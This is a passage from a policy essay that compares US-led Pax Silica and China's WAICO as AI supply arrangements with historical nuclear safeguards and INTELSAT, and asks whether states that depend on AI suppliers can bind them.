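At least two versions of the declaration exist. The one in the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* is milder than the December text.

| | December 2025 text | Lithuanian copy |
|---|---|---|
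| President Trump's call for American leadership | Included | Left out |
| Dependencies to reduce | "Coercive" | "Excessive" |
| Enforcing controls on technology | "Coordinating" | "Cooperation" |
| Networks to build | Only trusted ones, free from control by "countries or entities of concern" | "Trusted" ones |
| Access for trusted partners | Will "endeavor" to provide it | The same |

Most of the changes remove wording aimed at China. The Lithuanian copy does not list signatories, so it is unclear whether the EU or Kazakhstan signed this version. If they did, they joined without promising to keep Chinese equipment out of their networks. That would be a concession from Washington, though only in wording. The sentence on access is identical in both texts.

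The 35-government statement from June, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is vaguer still. The governments "aim to champion" rules that favour growth, "plan to deepen" cooperation on research and supply chains, and will "explore opportunities" to export AI technology together. The line on rules would matter most to governments considering strict AI laws, since the White House already favours light ones, so any adjustment the statement calls for would fall more on customers than on the supplier.

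A smaller group has gone a little further. At a retreat for founders on 15 November, the United States signed a San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. None of June's ten newcomers signed it. The declaration sets up five working groups on subjects such as supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security, but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

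*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, attacked Pax Silica as an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The group is small, and American export controls do restrict what China can buy, but Washington imposed the main ones before Pax Silica existed.

### The money and the Panama pilot

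In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Tanner and colleagues traced the money to an existing fund under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chipmaking. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

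The best-developed project is a cargo system that will start in Panama's ports. It would work roughly like this:

1. A company shipping chips, data-centre equipment or minerals attaches a cryptographic record, which lets officials check where the goods came from.
2. Software combines this record with the cargo manifest, customs declaration and shipping history, and estimates the risk that something is wrong.
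3. Low-risk shipments clear customs faster, and inspectors concentrate on the rest.

Panama's customs officers would keep the legal power to stop or release cargo. The country would get a faster port and up to three American awards of up to $50 million each. But the system would collect data on who ships AI hardware to whom. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative and expects real-time tracking to help enforce export controls. This resembles the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described, in which a state learns what passes through a hub. Whether Panama gets a good deal depends on who can read the data, and nobody has publicly settled that yet. Bureaucracy Times had found no award by 17 November.

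Under a trade agreement separate from Pax Silica, the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to Newswav. The EU will get useful hardware, but the purchases make it more reliant on an American supplier just as Brussels is promoting technological sovereignty. France had called Pax Silica colonisation, according to the headline of The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*.

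### Chips, cloud and models in one package

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It combines infrastructure, tools and models into ready-made AI systems for allies and partners. The American companies it selects get faster reviews of their export licences, priority for federal credit and help from US diplomats, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. Foreign customers may benefit from cheaper finance and simpler installation, but the programme's listed advantages go to the sellers.

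A package is also harder to leave than a single product. Suppose Kenya bought a hospital records system that ran an American model on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud. If Washington withdrew the model, the hospitals would still have their records and computers, but software built around that model might stop working. Kenya could require in the contract that the system also run on an open-weight model, but the programme's known terms don't require sellers to offer this.

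The June cut-off made that risk obvious. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that it showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to government decision makers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the cut-off might be an isolated case but expected companies to make contingency plans in case one layer of their product became unavailable. Applications to the programme closed on 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

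The evidence that governments went to the June summit for reassurance is weaker. The National (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the official who runs Pax Silica, said American work with the United Arab Emirates was more meaningful "in light of current events". But he also praised the Emirates' courage in a trying time, which sounds more like a reference to a security crisis in the Gulf than to a software ban. If partners did ask for a promise that their models would keep running, the text they signed does not contain one.

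### What the Shanghai agreement requires

WAICO is a more formal body, founded by a treaty that Magliveras (2026) explains article by article. The organisation covers only civilian AI and is meant to build a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, train people, bring national strategies and technical standards closer together, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. The matching platform is clearly a supply arrangement, and most members have much less AI to offer than China.

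Accounts of African participation differ mainly because more countries signed after the ceremony. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
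| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Reuters also counted ten African founders, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The total number of countries had reached 38 by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

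WAICO has two organs, a Council of all the members and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries out its decisions. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and decides by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto, so China could in principle lose a vote in an organisation it proposed and hosts.

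The numbers are less reassuring at the start, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first state to approve it, less than four months after the signing. Two of three members would make a quorum, and Magliveras warns that one vote could then decide a question. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. The larger problem is that China and two close partners could adopt the rules of procedure before most African members had ratified.

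The members' clearest duty is to pay yearly dues. These will follow a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts countries into ten classes and has a separate class for the least developed. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept gifts from companies, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could therefore fund courses that teach officials to use its products, unless enough members objected. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes.

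None of this obliges China or its companies to supply anything. Magliveras thinks the organisation might eventually adopt legally binding principles. For now, its listed functions are to match, promote and coordinate. The Council would need much stronger language to require a developer to keep a service running.

### What China offers

At the conference that opened the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. He also announced AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and said China would install its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). If the other 37 signatories shared the training places equally, each would get about 27 a year, which could help Lesotho's civil service noticeably but would hardly affect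 Brazil's. But Xi offered the places to developing countries generally, and because he made the offer in a speech, China can change it without breaking the agreement.

China's open-weight models are probably worth more to these countries, because a downloaded copy would keep working after a dispute with Beijing. Chinese developers give up the ability to cut off access, which American companies keep when they sell it over the internet. But the Chinese companies were already releasing these models before WAICO existed, and states can download them without joining. WAICO would deserve credit if it secured more, such as a promise to publish future versions or to fix security flaws in old ones.

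China has less computing power to share. Its planning agency published an action plan at the conference that lists "intelligent computing" among eight areas of cooperation. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the same event for wider access to computing power and advanced models. That request is hard for China to meet because American chip controls leave its own developers short of the best accelerators.

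The obligations in all these arrangements are lopsided or soft.

| Arrangement | What the supplier state accepts | What its partners accept |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration | Will try to give trusted partners access | The same general aims, including cooperation on technology controls |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | Intends to expand access to computing power | Aim for rules that favour growth |
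| American AI Exports Program | Helps selected American companies to sell | Customers pay for the package on the terms of their contracts |
| WAICO agreement | Dues and a year's notice before leaving | The same |
| China's training and weather projects | Promises made in a speech | No published duties |

In none of them does the supplier give up its power to decide who gets its next model.

### Minerals reverse the usual roles

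The best argument that Pax Silica is a real bargain is that the United States also depends on other countries. It needs critical minerals and rare earths, and China dominates much of the supply. Chile, Argentina, Australia and Kazakhstan have minerals to sell. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make memory chips, materials or machines that American companies cannot easily replace. According to Bean, one of the "clear-eyed realities" behind the initiative is that not even the United States can secure this supply chain alone.

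Coordination here could take the form of a long-term purchase contract. Suppose a refinery in Chile has to charge $12 a kilogram to cover its costs, while a Chinese competitor charges $9. No bank will lend to the refinery, because buyers will choose the cheaper product. If American, Japanese and Korean manufacturers together promise to buy ten years' output at $12, a bank can lend and the refinery can open. The buyers pay an extra $3 a kilogram for a supplier that Beijing cannot cut off. Each company might refuse to do this alone, since its rivals would go on buying at $9.

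Such a deal would count as coordination on the test's first two questions, because the buyers would be doing something new at a cost to themselves, but it has not happened yet. Writing after the June summit, Bean found few tangible results apart from the joint statement, the Panama pilot and a training scheme with Stanford University, and hoped for mineral purchase agreements by the first anniversary this December. The most costly step Pax Silica's members have taken together, the Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines, was not a result of Pax Silica, because those limits date from 2023.

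### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in Washington in June and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. International relations scholars call this hedging, or keeping ties with rival powers to avoid relying on either one.

Kazakhstan could get better terms by dealing with both Washington and Shanghai, and having minerals to sell helps. In the standards game, a rival's offer gave the original supplier a reason to make a concession. Other governments are keeping their options open too. Indonesia is a founder of WAICO, yet the Panama cargo project may expand there. Kenya, another founder, also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes alongside the United States and Britain.

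There is no public sign so far that either supplier has improved its offer to Kazakhstan. The ease of joining both groups also suggests that neither demands much. Under the December wording of the Pax Silica declaration, Kazakhstan would have expressed a hope to build only networks free from control by countries of concern, and a digital bridge with China would fit poorly with that hope. Under the Lithuanian wording, there would be no conflict. If Washington later made members choose, Kazakhstan would lose the freedom that made joining attractive.

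### The five questions

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No supplier has changed its terms of access; no joint mineral purchases announced | China made new training pledges alongside it; no clear change caused by the organisation, which is not yet fully operating |
| Cost | Staff time and a proposed $250 million fund | Dues for every member, and whatever China spends on its pledges |
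| Reach | Every signatory makes soft promises; the Commerce Department keeps its discretion | Members must pay and follow procedure, but no state or company must supply anything |
| Access | "Trusted partners" lost Fable 5 along with everyone else | Each member can vote in the Council, with no right to models or chips |
| Durability | Depends on Washington, which runs it through separate deals with each partner | Could outlive a quarrel with China on paper, but China is host and main supplier |

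For a country that mainly buys American models, Pax Silica comes close to ratifying dependence, because it endorses a "trusted" supply chain and leaves the supplier free to decide whom it trusts. It could serve Japan better, since Japanese firms control parts of the chain that the United States needs and the five working groups would give Japan a place to bargain. The Netherlands has similar leverage but did not sign the declaration that set up those groups. Both countries could demand a promise of notice before the next cut-off, but they have no procedure for enforcing it.

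WAICO's members have the opposite difficulty. Eighteen of them could pass a rule, over China's objection, requiring developers to give six months' warning before ending a service. But a Chinese company could ignore the rule, and most of the governments that voted for it would still need the company's models.

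## Can an institution built on dependence come to bind the supplier?

Votes in the Shanghai organization have little effect because most of the voters need the supplier's product. Governments were in a similar position earlier with nuclear energy and satellite communications. In both cases, they accepted arrangements that the United States dominated as the main supplier, and Washington later accepted limits it had not offered at the start.

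### Nuclear fuel that came with inspectors

The United States first tried to keep its nuclear technology to itself. A 1946 law stopped officials from sharing it even with Britain, a wartime partner. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so secrecy had plainly failed. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and Congress changed the law the next year.

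Dozens of governments then signed bilateral agreements with Washington. Each buyer got a reactor and the enriched uranium to run it. In return, it promised not to use either for weapons, kept records of the material and let American inspectors check them. Buyers had few alternatives, because until the 1970s American plants produced nearly all the enriched uranium on sale outside the communist countries. A power reactor also needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a buyer that broke its promise would soon need the seller again.

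Eisenhower had imagined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a bank of nuclear material. But buyers kept dealing directly with Washington, so the agency had almost nothing to store or inspect. That began to change in 1963, when the United States and Japan agreed that IAEA inspectors would replace American ones in Japan. Washington made similar agreements with other customers, on the understanding that it would regain its own inspection rights if the agency ever stopped inspecting.

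A government could admit an international inspector with less embarrassment than an American one. International inspection also helped Washington, which wanted Britain, Canada and other sellers to demand the same checks because buyers might otherwise choose the least demanding seller. The Soviet Union, which had opposed IAEA inspections, began to support them in 1963. The six members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had won even better terms by acting together. In 1958 they persuaded Washington to let Euratom inspect its own members' plants.

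### What the nuclear suppliers accepted and escaped

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned these separate deals into a general rule. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967.

| Subject | States without nuclear weapons | The five nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Must never make or acquire them | May keep their own but not pass them on |
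| Inspections | Must accept them on all peaceful nuclear material | No duty; all five later volunteered some sites |
| Exports to states without weapons | Only under IAEA inspection | The same |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | The same, with no timetable |

West Germany, Japan and other industrial buyers complained that inspections would burden their companies and might leak trade secrets, while their American rivals faced neither problem. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. The resulting agreement took effect only in 1980. The agency has inspected few of the eligible plants, since it has little reason to look for a secret weapons programme in a country known to have nuclear weapons.

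The duty on exports burdened suppliers more. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s in return for a promise of peaceful use, without inspections. The next year, seven suppliers began meeting in London, including the Soviet Union and France, which was still outside the treaty. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members published common export conditions in 1978. That year, under heavy American pressure, France backed out of selling Pakistan a plant that could extract plutonium. France had already signed the contract, which shows that it had planned to make the sale.

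The conditions had gaps. A 1978 American law required buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, including those they had built themselves. India refused, and when the United States stopped supplying fuel for its Tarapur power station, France supplied it instead. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same requirement only in 1992, and in 2008 it exempted India at Washington's urging. Buyers have no vote in the group. The suppliers did bind one another, but mainly to control their customers.

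### A satellite system with one majority owner

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to represent the United States in a global satellite system. According to *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT* (Shifflet, 1985), American officials expected to keep their monopoly on the technology and leave Comsat in charge indefinitely.

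In *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (Seavey, 1985), Carter, a State Department official who helped negotiate the satellite system, recalled that Comsat's first leaders wanted a separate deal with each country, as telephone companies had always made for undersea cables. Carter toured Europe in November 1962 and encouraged a wider agreement. European governments saw that Comsat could gain an advantage by negotiating with each of them separately, so they decided to bargain as a bloc.

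Neither side could run the service alone. Europe had no rocket that could launch the satellites. Comsat planned to raise $200 million from investors, enough to pay for the whole system, but a transatlantic call needs a telephone company at each end. Carter thought the system would not have been economically viable without European traffic. He was recalling events 20 years later, when he worked for the satellite organisation, but the terms of the deal fit his account.

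The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (INTELSAT) began under an interim agreement in August 1964. Each member's share of the votes equaled the share of the costs it paid, called its quota. Comsat, which also managed the system, started with 61%. The Western European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the other 8.5%.

For major decisions, such as the type of satellite or a large contract, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by 12.5 points. The rule is in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). It worked out as follows:

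- A proposal needed 61 + 12.5 = 73.5% of the votes. Everyone except Comsat had only 39%, so Comsat could block anything.
- If Western Europe voted against a proposal as a bloc, 69.5% remained, so Europe could also block it. No European country could do this alone.
- For the first satellites, the margin fell to 8.5 points if members had not decided within 60 days. Comsat, Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly the 69.5% they then needed, so Europe could delay the first system but not stop it.

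New members' quotas reduced everyone else's but could never total more than 17%. Comsat's 61% share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (83% of 61%), so it would keep its majority however many countries joined.

Poorer countries gained most from the choice of orbit. AT&T favoured satellites in lower orbits that move across the sky, so each ground station would need two or three expensive antennas to follow them. Carter believed that some European telephone authorities liked this design because calls to poorer countries would still have to pass through London and Paris. INTELSAT's first satellite, launched in 1965, instead stayed above one spot on the equator. A country with little traffic could reach a satellite like that with a single antenna.

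### How Comsat lost its majority

American negotiators had called the 1964 terms temporary to win quick signatures from Europeans who feared lasting domination by American technology. Members were to have a permanent agreement in force by January 1970. The interim terms would continue until that agreement replaced them, so delay suited Comsat. The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), took effect three years late, in February 1973, and changed Comsat's position a great deal.

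| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of each member's share | A fixed quota, diluted as others joined | Its use of the satellites |
| Comsat's votes | Always more than half | No more than 40% |
| Major decisions against Comsat's wishes | Impossible | Possible if no more than two other governors side with Comsat |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat on a six-year contract, then a director general who answers to the board |
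| Body with one vote per country | None | An assembly of governments, mostly with advisory powers |
| Members' own satellite systems | No procedure | Members must consult INTELSAT first, but it can only make recommendations |

The new agreement needed American consent because, under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, it could take effect only once governments with two-thirds of the old quotas had accepted it. Washington probably agreed for several reasons. It had promised new terms in 1964, and it would have struggled to defend a permanent majority to partners whose traffic it needed. Tying votes to use was also a principle that American officials could defend at home. Nixon (1972) welcomed the result in *Statement on Receiving Necessary Ratifications* as a "unique multinational venture for the peaceful use of outer space."

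Washington had another hold on its partners because it controlled the rockets. In January 1971, U. Alexis Johnson told Comsat's president, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, that the United States would guarantee launches for European regional satellites only if two-thirds of INTELSAT's assembly endorsed them. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of winning that vote against American opposition. The State Department also hoped that Europe would give up its own rocket programme and spend the money on the American one.

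The United States could therefore give up votes inside INTELSAT and still help decide who competed with the organization. Comsat and the U.S. government did not always agree on how to use that power. A declassified memo in the National Archives shows Comsat recommending a vote for a European regional proposal while an American official leaned against it. Europe built its own rocket anyway, and Ariane first flew in 1979.

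The United States later weakened INTELSAT by opening the market to competitors. Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout* describes the campaign against INTELSAT and Comsat that began in 1983 under Orion, a small company with no satellites or known customers. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing systems were in the national interest. Carter called this a grave mistake, because rivals would take the busiest routes and leave poorer countries paying more on the others. In 2001 the members turned INTELSAT into a private company. According to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?*, 85 countries had formed it as a treaty organisation.

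### What moved the supplier

Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the satellite system's structure to the interplay of technology and politics. Both contributed to the supplier's need for its customers. Comsat was selling international connections, so it needed telephone companies at the other end, such as the one in Paris. When a country refused an American reactor, the manufacturer lost only a sale, which may be one reason the nuclear suppliers conceded less.

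Rival suppliers gave buyers more choice but weakened the institutions in some ways. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were full. European customers were already building their own plants and buying from the Soviet Union. Washington could no longer impose inspection terms alone, so it needed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. INTELSAT had no comparable way to get its competitors to follow common rules.

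A date for reopening the terms gave buyers an advantage only if they used it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had such a date, as its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for promises that included a treaty to ban nuclear tests, so the buyers gave up their deadline before they could see whether the suppliers would keep their side. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the United States never ratified it and it has not entered into force.

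### The five questions

| | Nuclear safeguards | INTELSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Change | France abandoned a signed sale; suppliers stopped competing on lax terms | Comsat lost its majority and its role as manager |
| Cost | Lost exports; inspections fell mostly on buyers | Comsat gave up control and income; members paid for the system |
| Reach | Suppliers accept duties on exports, but almost none on their own weapons | Bound Comsat inside the organisation, but not the United States outside it |
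| Access | The treaty promises help with peaceful uses, but suppliers decide each sale | Every member could use the satellites, at the same rates for the same service |
| Durability | Inspections have outlasted the American fuel monopoly | Lasted nearly 30 years after Comsat lost its majority, then became a private company |

INTELSAT offers the better model for access. A small country that paid its charges did not need Comsat's approval for each call, whereas every reactor sale still needs a willing supplier.

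### Chips in the place of fuel

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on AI regulation, much as Washington once attached conditions to uranium. Governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home, and an International AI Agency would check that their rules met a common standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and access to AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

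The checks would rest on a registry that gives each chip its own identity and records who owns it. Inspectors would audit a random sample, and one suggested method is to send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. If a centre secretly uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for such a run, an inspector who challenges 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of hitting at least one of them (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). The inspector learns whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing. The registry matters more than the test, because the test cannot find an unregistered data centre.

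Belfield argues that chips suit this role better than nuclear goods do. Each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. This concentration makes buyers easier to control, but it does not by itself control the supplier. Kenya would lose its chip imports if its rules fell short, but the United States would be far harder to cut off because its own companies design the chips.

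The Netherlands and Taiwan, which make what American chip designers need, could apply the same condition to Washington, but that threat would be hard to carry out under any proposal. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the Dutch have so far followed Washington on export controls.

Belfield's other main idea, an American-led partnership in which allies would train frontier models together, looks more like INTELSAT. It would begin as a pilot project and gradually absorb competing projects. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by a single state or company. The INTELSAT record suggests that, before putting in money, allies should ask for a date to renegotiate, votes in proportion to use, a cap on the largest member's share, and access at equal prices. Without such terms, they would be paying for a project that Washington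 controlled.

Belfield wanted the agency to grow out of the safety institute network and the AI summits, which still have no right to inspect anyone. Chip controls are further along, and a licence could in principle require inspections.

### Buyers that pool their computing power

Dependent states could also start without the supplier by pooling computing power, as Chatham House proposes. Its examples include an EU action plan, a Brazilian programme that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that prices computing services in local currencies. Pricing in local currencies would help a Kenyan university that earns shillings but has to pay its cloud bill in dollars.

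A pool could borrow INTELSAT's voting rule to stop its largest member from taking over. Suppose 12 African governments shared a data centre and Nigeria used 55% of it. If votes followed use but were capped at 40%, the other 11 would split Nigeria's extra 15 points equally, gaining about 1.4 points each.

The pool would probably still buy Nvidia chips, so its bargaining power would depend on its size. Even a large pool of dependent states would be a minor buyer next to the American cloud companies. Nvidia can do without such a customer, whereas Comsat needed Europe. A pool would do better to ask for terms the seller can easily grant, such as notice before support ends, and to keep a second supplier ready.

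Governments would also have to want this. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. All the governments presented AI as a route to development, but few paid much attention to technological dependence. The sample of speeches is small and shows only what leaders say in public, and officials may worry more about dependence in private. Europe's telephone bloc, by contrast, formed because its members had already noticed that Comsat could divide them.

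### Where AI differs from uranium and satellites

A model is much easier to copy than fuel. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors can measure the material and seal the container. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The copy also does not run out, while a reactor operator has to come back for more uranium. This is why Belfield concentrates on chips, which are numerous and expensive enough to track. Belfield admits that the plan would be much weaker if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power or across many small sites.

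Private ownership of frontier models is a smaller obstacle than the government's reluctance to act for other countries. The American government owned all the enriched uranium in the country until 1964, and it controlled the rockets that launched INTELSAT's satellites. Private companies hold today's frontier models, but Comsat was a private company too, and the government still made it comply. In 1964 its chairman, Leo Welch, refused to send a negotiator to London unless Comsat led the delegation. State Department officials called him and read out a comment they planned to send to the securities regulator, which was reviewing Comsat's share sale. They intended to tell investors that there was no prospect of an international system. According to Carter, Welch gave in during the call. Washington showed in June 2026 that it can also make Anthropic comply within hours, but other countries would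 still have to persuade it to use that power on their behalf.

Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international agreements cannot bind a United States that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic imperative. He thinks other states should focus on how people use models at home. Schwab and colleagues' survey of 20 jurisdictions gives his argument some support. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. But Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. If several governments adopted the same duties, developers would find it harder to ignore each government individually.

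Open-weight models weaken a supplier's hold much as French fuel did at Tarapur. A ministry that can download a good Chinese model has less reason to accept inspections in return for access to an American one. This makes the ministry more independent, but it also weakens the incentive that would keep countries in a safeguards agreement. Nuclear inspections spread in the 1960s after the Soviet Union, the rival supplier, decided to support them, so an AI agreement would probably need China's support too. China is short of advanced chips and could gain from such an agreement, but American policy is to deny it those chips rather than trade them for inspections.

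A chip agreement would be easiest to enforce while few companies can make the best chips, but that is also when the United States least needs partners. American negotiators faced a similar choice in 1964, when Europe could not launch a satellite, and they accepted temporary terms because they wanted Europe's traffic and a quick agreement. A dependent state that wants such a concession from an AI supplier needs to find something the supplier wants as much.
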